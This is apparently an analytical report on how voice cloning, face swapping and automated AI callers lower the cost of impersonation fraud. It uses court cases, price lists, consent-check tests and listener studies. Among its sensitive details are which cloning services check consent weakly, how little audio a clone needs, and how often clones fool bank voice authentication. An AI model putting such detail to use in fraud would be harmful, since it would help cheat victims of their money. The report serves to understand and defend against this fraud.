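# How far AI lowers the cost of convincing voice and video impersonation

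## What an impersonation attack involves and what it cost before AI

An impersonation attack is a fraud or intrusion in which the attacker poses as a particular person, such as a relative or a boss, or as a representative of a trusted organization, such as a bank or a tax office. Fraudsters did this by telephone, and later by video call, long before software could copy a voice. AI can now imitate a particular person's voice from a sample (voice cloning), put one person's face over another's on video, write the script and hold the conversation. How much cheaper this makes an attack depends on which parts of the work AI takes over and what those parts cost when people did them.

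AI was a small part of one recent American impersonation fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), David Anthony Sanchez posed as the online streamer N3ON to convince the organisers of a memecoin, a type of cryptocurrency, that the streamer had agreed to promote it. He opened online accounts and signed agreements in N3ON's name, and wrote to the organisers as both the streamer and the streamer's representative. He also sent them an AI-generated recording in N3ON's voice that confirmed the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, and Sanchez turned much of it into dollars through transactions designed to hide its origin. The recording is the only use of AI that the prosecutors described, and without a comparable fraud that didn't use one, we can't tell how much of the $260,000 it brought in.

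### Six stages, and three things they use up

Sanchez's fraud followed the same stages as most impersonation attacks. The attacker chooses a target, collects information and samples of a voice or face, creates the false identity, makes contact, holds the conversation, and moves the stolen money to where it can be spent (the cash-out). Each stage takes some mix of money, skill and time, and AI may reduce one of these without reducing the others.

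Money is what the attacker spends on tools, data, accounts and wages, in dollars per attempt. It includes fixed costs, such as equipment, which the attacker pays once, and marginal costs, which recur with each attempt. Time is the number of hours people work per attempt; the delay between first contact and payment is worth recording separately. Skill is harder to measure. One usable measure is the training or practice a novice needs to succeed as often as an experienced fraudster. Another is the gap in success rate between novices and experts who have the same tools and work the same number of hours.

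Money, time and skill are partly interchangeable. A gang can hire a good talker, but an amateur working alone often can't, even with time to spare. A single total in dollars would therefore hide much of the difference between attackers.

### The call-centre baseline

The fraud that call centres in India ran against Americans between 2012 and 2016 shows what these stages required when people did all the talking. Callers posed as officers of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or the immigration service and threatened people with arrest or deportation over debts that did not exist. *21 Sentenced in Massive India-Based IRS Phone Scam Operation* (Reints, 2018) reports more than 15,000 victims and losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

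Choosing targets and collecting information took little besides money. The callers worked from lead lists and from information they bought from data brokers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *24 Defendants Sentenced in Multimillion Dollar India-Based Call Center Scam*. AI can save little work where a bought list is good enough. It could save many hours in an attack on one chosen person, which requires research on the target. An attacker who wants to clone a voice must also find a recording of it.

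The cost of the false identity was mostly fixed. A police commissioner explained in Quartz's *The taxman from Thane* that the victim's phone showed the IRS as the caller. According to TheTaxBook, one alleged ringleader bought a special script to make his staff sound more authentic, and the script then went to several call centres. A language model could write such a script, but a gang that shares one script among hundreds of callers already pays very little per caller for it.

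Contacting targets and talking to them took up nearly all the labour. In October 2016 police near Mumbai raided nine call centres running the IRS fraud, detained 772 workers and estimated the takings at about 10 million rupees ($150,000) a day, according to DW's *Police break up US tax scam ring in Mumbai* (2016). Staff worked from 7 pm to 4.30 am, and the police seized equipment worth 10 million rupees, according to Business Standard's *Dial a crime*. The equipment was therefore worth about one day's takings. If all 772 people worked the full shift, the fraud brought in about $194 per person per night, or $20 an hour.

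Wages seem to have taken a small share of that. A call-centre worker claimed that staff earned 2 rupees for every dollar they brought in, or 3 cents at the exchange rate of the time. TheTaxBook got the claim second-hand, and it leaves out any fixed salary. If it is roughly right, replacing the callers with free machines would have saved the owners only about $4,500 a day out of $150,000. Cheap automation would matter more to frauds that bring in too little per call to pay a human, and to gangs that cannot recruit, train and supervise hundreds of people.

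Skill and time were the scarcer inputs. The Week described a caller in his mid-twenties whom the gang had trained to speak impeccable American English. The security firm Sophos (2016) quoted the Wall Street Journal's account of a recording in which a caller with a heavy Indian accent made the threats and then passed the victim to a "senior treasury officer". Splitting the work this way lets a gang use its best talkers only on people who are already frightened. Most calls failed. Over three years the US tax administration received more than 1.7 million complaints about fake IRS agents, and Quartz reported just over 8,800 people who had paid, or about one for every 190 complaints. Many people hang up and never report the call, so the true rate per call was probably lower. An automated caller, a system that holds a phone conversation with no human operator, would save the hours that staff spent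 on people who never paid.

Cashing out required people in the United States, and better speech or text would have helped them very little. A network of "runners" turned gift cards, prepaid cards and wire transfers into usable money for a fee or a percentage, often under fake names. The longest prison sentence in the American case, 20 years, went to the manager of a crew of runners in Chicago.

### The fake Le Drian

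A French gang took the opposite approach and spent heavily on a few rich targets. In 2015 and 2016 its members posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and his staff, and asked business people, heads of state and religious leaders for money for secret operations, usually to ransom hostages. France officially pays no ransoms, which gave the fake minister a reason to ask private people for the money.

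The NZ Herald reported from the trial that a supposed member of the minister's circle rang first, then the "minister" spoke by phone, and finally the gang staged a Skype call. On that call, a man in a custom-made silicone mask sat in a replica of Le Drian's office, with flags and a portrait of the president. The gang kept the call short, the connection poor and the lighting bad. It also researched its targets. According to KVIA's *Victims thought they were paying millions to free hostages*, a CNN report, the caller knew how many children one target had, and the gang knew of another's past in the police, which he believed was nowhere on the internet. Mediapart noted that Le Drian was not especially well known abroad, which apparently made the fake more believable.

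Published totals for the theft differ. The CNN report, from before the verdict, gave 80 million euros. Free Malaysia Today's *Fraudsters who posed as French minister to steal €55 mil* (2020), on the appeal ruling of 9 September 2020, gave 55 million from three victims. Prosecutors said that the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, sent 20 million euros in five transfers, and that 7.7 million of it vanished after three of the transfers were frozen. The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac sent $47 million, or 42 million euros in the conversion that DW's *France* (2020) used, and French press reports said that the owner of the wine estate Château Margaux sent 6 million. These sums come to 68 million euros, or just under 56 million if only the vanished part of the Aga Khan's money is counted. The court figure therefore probably leaves out the money that the banks stopped, which would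 explain at least part of the difference.

In March 2020 a Paris court sentenced Gilbert Chikli to 11 years and Anthony Lasarevitsch to seven. Both had denied the charges. The appeal court cut Chikli's term to 10 years and upheld Lasarevitsch's, Courthouse News reported.

The gang approached more than 150 people and three paid, a success rate of 2% at most. But 55 million euros over 150 targets averages more than 360,000 euros each, so the price of a mask and a stage set hardly mattered. It was harder to find somebody who could play a minister to a suspicious millionaire. Chikli once said of his earlier cons, "You've either got the gift or you haven't," and experts at the trial matched his voice to the fake minister's.

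In February 2025 fraudsters ran almost the same plot in Italy with AI. *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025) describes calls to some of the country's richest people from someone posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, who asked each for about 1 million euros to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers of just over 470,000 euros each, according to L'Unione Sarda. The gang worked by phone, so it needed no mask, and voice cloning replaced a gifted mimic. People still seem to have done much of the other work, such as posing as the minister's staff and supplying bank details as a "General Giovanni Montalbano". That makes it a hybrid attack, in which people do some of the work and AI does the rest. It failed at the last stage, at least in Moratti's case, because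 investigators found and blocked his money in a Dutch account (ANSA, *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case*, 2025).

### Recorded clips and live conversation

Impersonators can use three kinds of software, which reduce the work in different ways. Text-to-speech turns written text into speech in a stock or cloned voice. Voice conversion changes a speaker's voice into someone else's while keeping the words and timing the same. Face swapping puts another person's face on a recorded or live video of a performer, who supplies the movement. Voice conversion removes the need for a mimic, but a person still has to spend time on every call. Text-to-speech can save that time too, if a language model writes the replies.

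According to *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), voice conversion software separates what is said in a recording from the features of the speaker's voice, replaces those features with the target's, and rebuilds the sound. Live systems now do this with a delay of under a tenth of a second. The paper calls text-to-speech unsuitable for live fraud because it has to wait for text and loses a speaker's natural rhythm. The delay is a real handicap, but the claim is too strong as a general rule, since automated callers use text-to-speech to answer people live.

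A recorded clip is much easier to make than a live conversation, whichever software the attacker uses. The attacker can generate many versions of a clip and use the best one, and the target cannot interrupt. In a live conversation there are no retakes, and the software has a fraction of a second to produce each piece of speech. It also has to cope with background noise, interruptions and, on video, a head that turns or a hand that crosses the face. A person or program also has to decide what to say next. Sanchez needed only a clip. D'Alessandro reported that it was unclear in the Crosetto case whether the targets heard a recording or a voice that software was altering as the fraudster spoke. Altering a voice live would take a considerably more capable attacker, whereas a recording would be a simple trick inside an otherwise human fraud.

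### What "high-quality" can mean

Writers on deepfakes often call a fake "high-quality" without saying what it does well. A fake can sound or look real, which researchers test by asking people to tell it from the real thing. It can stand up to questions, which can only be tested in conversation. Or it can get the target to act, which is measured by the compliance rate, the share of targets who do what the impersonator asks.

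In July 2024, a Ferrari executive took a call from a cloned voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, that convincingly imitated his southern Italian accent. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonations and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up (Lepido, 2024, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*). That year, David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had a video call with a man who "clearly" appeared to be the former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko. Cameron became suspicious only when the man asked for other people's phone numbers (The Journal, 2024, *David Cameron victim of hoax call*).

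A poor imitation can also succeed. Mendoza (2022), in *Poland's president was tricked by Russian comedians impersonating Emmanuel Macron*, described a prankster with an attempted French accent who kept President Andrzej Duda on the phone just after a missile had hit a Polish village. The champagne producer Bruno Paillard found the fake Le Drian's image "not very precise" and his voice a little strange, and was given the excuse that the minister was in a bunker. Paillard went to the police, but three others paid. Senegal's president, Macky Sall, saw through the same fake because it addressed him with the formal *vous*, while the real Le Drian called him *tu*, a mistake that a better mask would not have fixed. A test in which listeners cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one therefore shows how closely the imitation resembles the person, but not how many people would send money.

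### Uplift, baseline and capability ceiling

Uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves, or in what it costs, that is due to access to AI. It always needs a baseline: what the same attacker could do with existing tools and labour. The capability ceiling is something else, the best result that a system can reach under favourable conditions, whatever the cost. An invented example shows how far apart they can be:

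- Human callers: $10 a call, 1 call in 100 succeeds, so each success costs $1,000.
- AI system: $1 a call, 1 call in 100 succeeds, so each success costs $100.
- Uplift: none in the success rate, tenfold in the cost per success.

The AI system can make a fraud profitable without raising its success rate, so a study that compared only success rates would find no benefit from it. If the average victim loses $500, the attacker loses a net $500 per success with human callers but makes a net $400 with the AI system. Economic models of the attacker make this calculation in full.

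How much AI helps also depends on what the attacker could already do. A cloned voice may help someone who cannot do impressions a lot, but add almost nothing for the gang that impersonated the minister Le Drian, who said, "They did a good job of imitating my voice."

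## What the tools and the labour sell for

Cloned voices have been available for a few dollars since at least 2023. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), a report published that May by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, described many cloning tools as free to anyone who registered, and the paid ones as rarely costing more than $5 a month. The tools could produce a recorded message in someone else's voice, but Recorded Future judged that they could not yet hold a live conversation. The price of a clip like the one Sanchez sent therefore had little room to fall. Since then the free tools have improved, and companies have begun selling automated live conversation for a few cents a minute.

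### Recorded clips

ElevenLabs, the service that Recorded Future examined most closely, stopped offering cloning to free users after people used it to make a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. NBC Miami reported that a clone there cost $5 in March 2025. The entry price has risen slightly since then, if anything, as the cheapest plan with cloning cost $6 a month in November 2026, with the first month at $1, according to ElevenLabs' price list. That plan includes about 30 minutes of speech, and each extra minute costs about 20 cents.

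Speechify's price rose much more. In March 2025, NBC Miami listed it among four services that cloned voices for free. By July 2026, cloning required a plan advertised at $19 a month, according to *Draft Complaint* (2026), in which the Consumer Federation of America asks American regulators to act against the company. The complaint also says that Speechify charges for a full year at once and gives no refunds, so a customer would have to pay $228 up front. The federation is an advocacy group trying to win a case, but the listed price is easy to check.

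Nobody has to pay either company, because several good cloning models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) introduced one in January 2026, under a licence that permits almost any use. In November 2026 the company Zyphra released another, ZONOS3-Mini, which runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone, according to *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). A free model takes some skill to install and needs a suitable computer, but after that each clip costs only electricity.

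Free voice clones vary a lot in quality. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played three listeners pairs of clips with the same words, one real and one cloned, and asked which was real. The listeners mistook Qwen3-TTS's clone for the real voice in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, where guessing would give 50%. Three other free models reached 9% at most. The test was small, and fooling these listeners was harder than fooling the victim of a phone fraud, who has no genuine recording to compare.

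Developers' own scores are a poor substitute for tests with listeners. Clark and colleagues used software to rate how similar two voices are, on a scale from 0 to 100. On everyday recordings, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 77.3 against the person they copied, close to the 79.3 for two genuine recordings of the same person. In tests by Baroudi and colleagues, a model called XTTS-v2 had the best combined automatic score on recordings of meetings, but listeners took its clones for real in only 6% of rounds.

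### How much audio a clone needs

An attacker who wants a particular person's voice also needs a recording of it, and cloning services now accept much shorter recordings than before. In 2023 ElevenLabs' paying customers uploaded a one-minute sample, and the company now accepts ten seconds in total. Speechify takes clips of 5 to 60 seconds, the Qwen Team advertises cloning from three seconds, and Zyphra trained ZONOS3-Mini on reference clips as short as one second.

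A good clone takes more audio than these minimums. ElevenLabs recommends one to two minutes of clean audio for its "instant" clones and 30 minutes to three hours for its "professional" ones. *Instant vs Professional Cloning*, a guide from another vendor, Smallest.ai, also distinguishes between the 5 to 15 seconds needed to capture the basic character of a voice and the 45 minutes or more of high-quality recording needed for intonation, accent and emotion.

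Very short samples can also fail outright. One of Qwen3-TTS's two cloning methods needs a transcript of the sample. Baroudi and colleagues changed one word of the transcript and used the length of the output to flag speech that probably contained repeated, skipped or invented words. They flagged 65% of outputs when the transcript had three words and under 20% when it had more than eight. Their test overcounts such errors, but the pattern is clear enough.

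The shorter minimum recording matters little for impersonating a minister or a chief executive, because hours of their speech are online. It matters more for frauds that imitate an ordinary person's relative, who may have only a few short clips in public.

| Date | Service or model | Price of cloning | Sample of the voice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commercial services | Free to about $5 a month | 1 minute at ElevenLabs | Recorded Future |
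| March 2025 | ElevenLabs | $5 | Not given | NBC Miami |
| March 2025 | Resemble AI | $1 | Not given | NBC Miami |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | Free | 3 seconds | *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* |
| July 2026 | Speechify | $19 a month, a year at a time | 5 to 60 seconds | Consumer Federation of America |
| November 2026 | ElevenLabs | $6 a month | 10 seconds or more | ElevenLabs |
| November 2026 | ZONOS3-Mini | Free | 1 to 60 seconds in training | Clark and colleagues |

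### Consent checks

Companies that sell voice cloning forbid customers to copy a voice without permission, but most have done little to enforce the rule. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test in which it tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio on six commercial services. It concluded that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked the user only to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew (2025).

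The other two did more. Resemble AI required users to record the voice live, but the testers got round this easily. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement. In its account of the test, NBC Miami called Descript's check somewhat effective, but IT Brew reported that Consumer Reports thought it was easy to bypass.

The weakness predates 2025, and at least one company seems to have left it in place since. In *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, Huo (2024) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that popular tools let users imitate political leaders. In 2026 the people who prepared the Consumer Federation of America's complaint opened Speechify accounts with only an email address. They cloned the voices of a private person and of Joe Biden, and had the service's voices read the scripts of known frauds, including a fake grandchild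 begging for bail money. Speechify asked users to read a set text aloud before cloning a voice, but according to the complaint it never checked that they had.

ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* describes a stronger check, a "Voice Captcha" that confirms that the uploaded audio matches the user's own voice. The company requires it for professional clones, which need at least half an hour of audio. The page mentions no such check for instant clones, which suit a fraudster better because they are cheaper and need far less audio.

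Payment records may deter attackers more than the tick-box does. Recorded Future found that fraudsters worried about being identified, because ElevenLabs said it held data, including payment-card details, that could link an abusive account to its owner. Some looked for anonymous alternatives, and others advertised compromised paid accounts for sale. In 2023 the alternatives sounded noticeably worse and took longer to use. An attacker who can run Qwen3-TTS or ZONOS3-Mini can now clone a voice without a payment card or anybody's consent. Better checks at the commercial services would therefore mainly hold back people who lack the skill to run a free model, though they may still be a large share of would-be fraudsters.

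### Live conversation by the minute

The price of live conversation has fallen much faster than the price of clips. On 1 October 2024 OpenAI opened a service for building software that listens and talks back (OpenAI, *Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024). It charged by the audio token, the small unit of sound that the model processes, at $100 per million tokens of audio input and $200 per million of output. *Voice-to-Voice and More for GPT-4o API* converted those rates to about 6 cents a minute for listening and 24 cents for speaking. If each side talks half the time, a call costs about 15 cents a minute.

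By August 2025 the rates were $32 and $64, according to *OpenAI releases gpt-realtime and updates API for voice applications*. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced the next version on 7 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the new version reasons better and costs the same per audio token. If a minute of speech still takes as many tokens as in 2024, the same call now costs about 5 cents a minute, a third of the original price.

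Actual bills are higher. Fora Soft, a company that builds voice agents, warns that tokens accumulate during a call and estimates that a ready-made platform adds 5 to 8 cents a minute. Its price comparison, updated in November 2026, also lists a newer OpenAI product, GPT-Live, at a flat 5 cents per minute of session, including silence. The other parts of an automated caller cost little. LiveKit, which sells them separately, lists speech recognition at a quarter of a cent to about one cent a minute.

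ElevenLabs' prices also fell. Its *We cut our pricing for Conversational AI* announced calls at 10 cents a minute, about half the earlier price on two of its plans. That price excluded the language model that decides what to say, which ElevenLabs was paying for itself for the time being. Mulliner's *We've lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go* later announced a cut to 8 cents, and in late November 2026 ElevenLabs charged that rate on every plan from the free one to the $990 one.

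OpenAI launched its service with six preset voices, so a fraudster could not have used it to copy the voice of a victim's relative. But many impersonation attacks don't require copying a particular person's voice. The callers who posed as IRS officers imitated nobody in particular, so a stock voice would have been enough.

All of these prices are for audio. None of the companies' price lists includes live face swapping, so they don't show what it costs to fake a video call.

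### What a human caller costs

Automated callers compete with human callers, whose wages in the Indian call centres were very low. At the reported 3 cents per dollar of takings, each of the 772 workers detained near Mumbai earned about $5.80 a night, or one cent per minute of the shift. An automated caller, at 8 cents a minute, looks eight times as expensive.

That comparison may make the machine look too expensive, because the gang pays a person for the whole shift, including time spent waiting for somebody to pick up, while ElevenLabs charges only for minutes of calls. At 8 cents a minute, $5.80 buys about 73 minutes of conversation, so a human is cheaper only if they talk for longer than that each night. If the gang paid a hypothetical fixed $10 a night on top of the wage, the machine would be cheaper for anyone who talked for less than about 200 minutes. The wage figures date from 2016,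 and pay has probably risen since.

In rich countries, AI callers are much cheaper than human ones. Eight cents a minute is $4.80 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage. In 2016, a gang that wanted native-sounding American callers had to pay American wages or train people to sound American, as the Indian call centres did.

Automation also saves the cost of recruiting and supervising workers, which wages don't include. ElevenLabs' $6 plan allows six calls at once and its $990 plan allows 40. OpenAI stopped limiting simultaneous sessions in February 2025. Someone with one of these accounts could therefore run the equivalent of a small call centre without 772 employees whom the police could find. But the company can close the account. List prices also leave out the cost of phone lines and failed calls, which experiments with automated callers measure better.

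### What criminals charge each other

In 2023 fraudsters paid much more than the list price for the same technology. Recorded Future found specialists advertising custom clones, mostly on the messaging service Telegram. Some charged $1,000 or more, at least 200 times the price of a month's subscription to a legitimate tool.

The extra money bought skill and access. Fraudsters in the former Soviet states told each other they had trouble getting paid accounts from there. Many spoke poor English, and others wanted clones in languages the tools handled badly. An English speaker with a credit card had none of these problems and could already use AI to make a cloned clip for almost nothing, while a Russian speaker might still have needed to hire an expert.

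Those obstacles have shrunk. ElevenLabs now lists 74 languages, Qwen3-TTS covers ten, and Zyphra tested ZONOS3-Mini on 35. The free models also remove the need for an account. Paying a specialist $1,000 should make much less sense in 2026, at least for a simple recorded message.

Even the 2023 price is only what sellers asked. Several customers complained that the clones were not worth the money, and forums, which settle such disputes themselves, banned sellers during arbitration, including one known as "DeepFakeSpace". An advertisement at $1,000 therefore does not show how many people paid, or whether the clone would have fooled anyone.

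The most detailed recent price is for ATHR, a platform for vishing, or phishing by voice call. It sold on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits, according to *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (16 April 2026) by the email-security company Abnormal AI. An attack starts with an email containing a fake security alert and a phone number. People who call the number reach either a human operator or an automated voice, which follows a ten-part script to try to get a six-digit login code. The package also includes the email software and fake login pages for eight brands, among them Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

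The synthetic voice accounts for little of that price. At ElevenLabs' rate, $4,000 would buy 50,000 minutes of live conversation, or more than 800 hours. ATHR's buyers pay mostly for a finished kit that one person can run from a browser, and probably also for a supplier that doesn't ban fraud. According to Abnormal AI, attackers before ATHR had to combine separate systems for email, calls and fake pages, and needed trained callers. ATHR replaces the skill and time described in the first section with a fixed cost of $4,000.

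An automated agent that answers calls prompted by a fake alert email saves less time per victim than an automated cold-caller would. The IRS scam callers spent most of their hours finding people who might believe them, but only people who already half believe the alert ring the number in the email, so a human operator would waste few hours on them. The agent mainly spares the buyer from finding and training that operator.

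For a successful gang, the commission would soon exceed the fee. A buyer who made $1 million in profit would owe $100,000. The Indian callers reportedly received 3% of takings rather than profits, but 10% of profits is the larger sum for any gang whose costs are below 70% of its takings. Automation of this kind is therefore not obviously cheaper than low-paid human callers, although the commission also covers the rest of the kit. Abnormal AI does not explain how the sellers check a buyer's profits, which buyers have an incentive to understate.

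Abnormal AI gives little evidence of how well ATHR works. One screenshot of the control panel shows 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but those could be real attacks, tests or a sales demonstration. Another shows email addresses and passwords that the fake pages had captured. The post doesn't include the share of callers who handed over a code, the number of people who had bought the platform at the asking price, or any recording or test of how the automated caller sounds. ATHR's panel labels the speech engine "ATHR TTS", which Abnormal AI calls custom-branded, so the sellers may have put their own name on somebody else's product.

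Many of the figures on criminal AI come from security companies that sell protection against it. Abnormal AI's post ends by recommending the kind of email filter the company makes. *The Voice of Fraud*, from the security firm Group-IB, reports that voice-cloning subscriptions cost as little as a few dollars a month, which the cloning companies' own price lists confirm. It also reports that Group-IB staff and the broadcaster Channel News Asia cloned a journalist's voice on a free trial. The same page projects $40 billion in worldwide losses from AI-enabled fraud by 2027 without naming a source, and low subscription prices are not evidence for that figure.

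## Listening and viewing tests: how good the fakes are

Researchers test how convincing a clone is by playing recordings to volunteers and asking one of two questions. In an identity test, volunteers judge whether two recordings are of the same person. In an authenticity test, they judge whether a recording is of a real person or AI-generated. The same clone can do well in one test and badly in the other.

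### Same person, or real recording?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) ran both tests on one set of clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They copied the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning, using two recordings of each person. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs that contained a real voice and its clone. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. In the authenticity test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time. They recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real.

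The clones passed as the right person about 80% of the time and as a real recording 39% of the time. The headline figure of 60% is how often listeners caught a clone, so it can't be compared directly with the 80%, which is how often a clone passed. A clone can probably have the right pitch and accent and still sound slightly artificial. The instructions also differed, since nobody told the identity listeners that some voices might be AI, while the authenticity listeners knew this and had heard examples. A parent who answers a call from a supposed daughter is closer to the identity listeners, but compares the voice with a memory rather than a clip heard moments earlier.

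The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 80% figure but leaves out the results for real pairs and for strangers, without which it is hard to interpret. In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger pool of 1,290 listeners heard clones of 100 American public figures as the real person only 59% of the time. But they also heard two real recordings of the same person as the same person only 69% of the time, and mistook a similar stranger for that person 26% of the time. The recordings came from different interviews, and a voice changes with mood, health and microphone (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Voiceprint Fallacy*). When both real clips came from the same interview, listeners heard them as the same person 91% of the time.

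The two studies give similar results. On a scale where a similar stranger scores 0 and another real recording of the same person scores 100, the clones score about 81 in the study by Barrington and colleagues and 77 in the one by Tang and Groh. The comparison is rough because one study reports medians and the other averages.

### More suspicion, and better fakes

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the results of an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether speech was real or fake. They made 35,532 judgments on real speech and on the output of 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. A 2021 study used the same game with 472 players and 13 systems. Between the two studies, players' accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while their accuracy on fakes changed little, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws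 in fakes as well as they used to, but have become more suspicious of everything they hear.

Suspicion alone can't explain those numbers. Listeners who answer "fake" more often should catch more fakes as well as reject more real speech, but these players didn't catch more fakes. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from sensitivity, the ability to tell fake from real, which it measures as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of fakes that listeners call fake, F is the share of real clips that they call fake, and z converts a share into a distance in standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The players' d′ fell from about 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. If it had stayed at 1.21 while their suspicion rose to its 2026 level, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes instead of 71%. So the fakes apparently did improve, and the extra suspicion hid most of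 the improvement.

The real recordings may explain part of the change. Some of those in the new game come from a collection published in 2022, so the 2021 players cannot have heard them, and these recordings may be harder to judge. The players were also unusual listeners because they chose to take part and learned the right answer after every clip, which raised their accuracy from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth. The game also showed them the most deceptive fakes more often. Müller works partly for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.

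An attacker cares more about the best available tool than about the average of 138. Listeners caught 61% of the fakes from commercial services and 66% of those from systems built like language models, but 75% to 77% of those from two other common designs. A fake made with a commercial service would therefore pass as real about 39% of the time, the same rate Barrington and colleagues found.

Suspicion also protects people less on the phone than in the game, where half of the clips were fake. Suppose that one call in 1,000 from a relative is fake. Someone as suspicious as the 2026 players who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would reject about 359 of the 999 genuine calls and still have a 29% chance of believing the fake one. Almost anyone would learn to ignore their suspicion. It would hinder attackers only if it led people to make an easy check, such as calling back.

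Listeners are suspicious of human fraudsters too. Players accepted a real human voice 64% of the time and a commercial AI voice 39% of the time. A gang that already has good talkers and does not need a particular person's voice therefore does not become more believable by switching to AI, though it may save money.

### Stock voices reading scam scripts

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested the kind of fraud in which any human-sounding voice will do. They wrote the first 10 to 15 seconds of four scam calls, about a bank account, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Two stock AI voices from Play.ht and two Americans hired online read the scripts. Twenty-two people then judged 16 clips each and got 37.5% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

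The 22 people made 352 judgments between them, which would be enough to rule out bad luck if the judgments were independent. They weren't, because the study used only four voices. If the two human readers happened to sound stiff, every listener would have made the same mistake, and reading aloud a script with the "uh"s and "um"s written in is hard to do naturally. The low score itself points that way. People who hear no difference score about 50%, and only people who hear a difference and misread it score reliably below that. (The researchers also report a sensitivity near zero, which doesn't fit with 37.5%.)

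The study supports the claim that a stock voice anyone can rent can pass for human in the opening seconds of a scam call, and that pauses, filler words and emotion are poor clues. It can't show how often the general public would be fooled, or that AI sounds more human than people do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared 40 human voices with 40 clones of them and found that the clones could sound as real as the humans, but not more so. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, which might suit a caller who poses as a tax officer.

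### What more effort buys

*From One Stolen Utterance*, an IEEE security study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, modelled a lone fraudster, who can't make fakes as good as a wealthy laboratory's. The attacker had one 15-second recording of the victim, five ready-made cloning tools and no skill in adjusting the results. The clones still fooled 30 listeners more than 68% of the time. Listeners' existing opinions and knowledge about voice cloning made a difference of about 11 percentage points.

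Other researchers put more work into their clones. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of speech per voice and remade any clip with audible faults. For *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (2025), López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues made at least three versions of every clone and had at least three people choose the best. This takes hours of work rather than money, and it helps only with recorded clips.

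None of these studies increased the effort put into a fake while keeping the voices, listeners and questions the same, so we don't know how much an extra hour of work improves it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the improvement comes in the first few minutes. If so, the attacker's skill would matter less than it did for the gang that impersonated Le Drian, which depended on one gifted mimic.

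Voice-authentication systems are easier to fool than people. In the same study, clones got past open-source systems more than 96% of the time. At a national bank that let customers log in by voice, they broke into more than 69% of the test accounts within three attempts. Extra attempts cost an attacker almost nothing, so the success rate over several tries is the relevant one.

### Whose voices clone badly

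Voice cloning works much better for some victims than for others, which an average success rate doesn't show. For 26% of the clone pairs that Tang and Groh tested, most listeners said the clone and the original were different people, and for another 16% the vote was tied. A fraudster who needs one particular voice may therefore get a bad copy, and may not notice if he has never met the person.

Accent can affect how closely a voice clone resembles the original. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using three cloning systems and about 20 seconds of audio per person. The 67 listeners rated clones of the standard speakers as closer to the originals than clones of the accented speakers. They also found the clones easier to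 understand than the real recordings, especially for the accented speakers, which suggests that the software removed some of the accent. Automatic similarity scores did not show the accent gap once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's voice normally varies, so developers who rely on such scores could miss the problem.

The study excluded listeners from the same dialect region as the accented speakers. A victim's family usually shares the accent and would probably notice more readily how cloning changes it. Cloning may therefore work less well against a family with a strong regional accent than against a company whose chief executive speaks the standard language.

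The choice of tool also matters, and no service is best everywhere. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), people with a range of accents generally found ElevenLabs' clones of their own voices more faithful than Speechify's, and this held for every accent. In the Mandarin study, however, ElevenLabs' clones got lower similarity ratings than its two rivals' clones.

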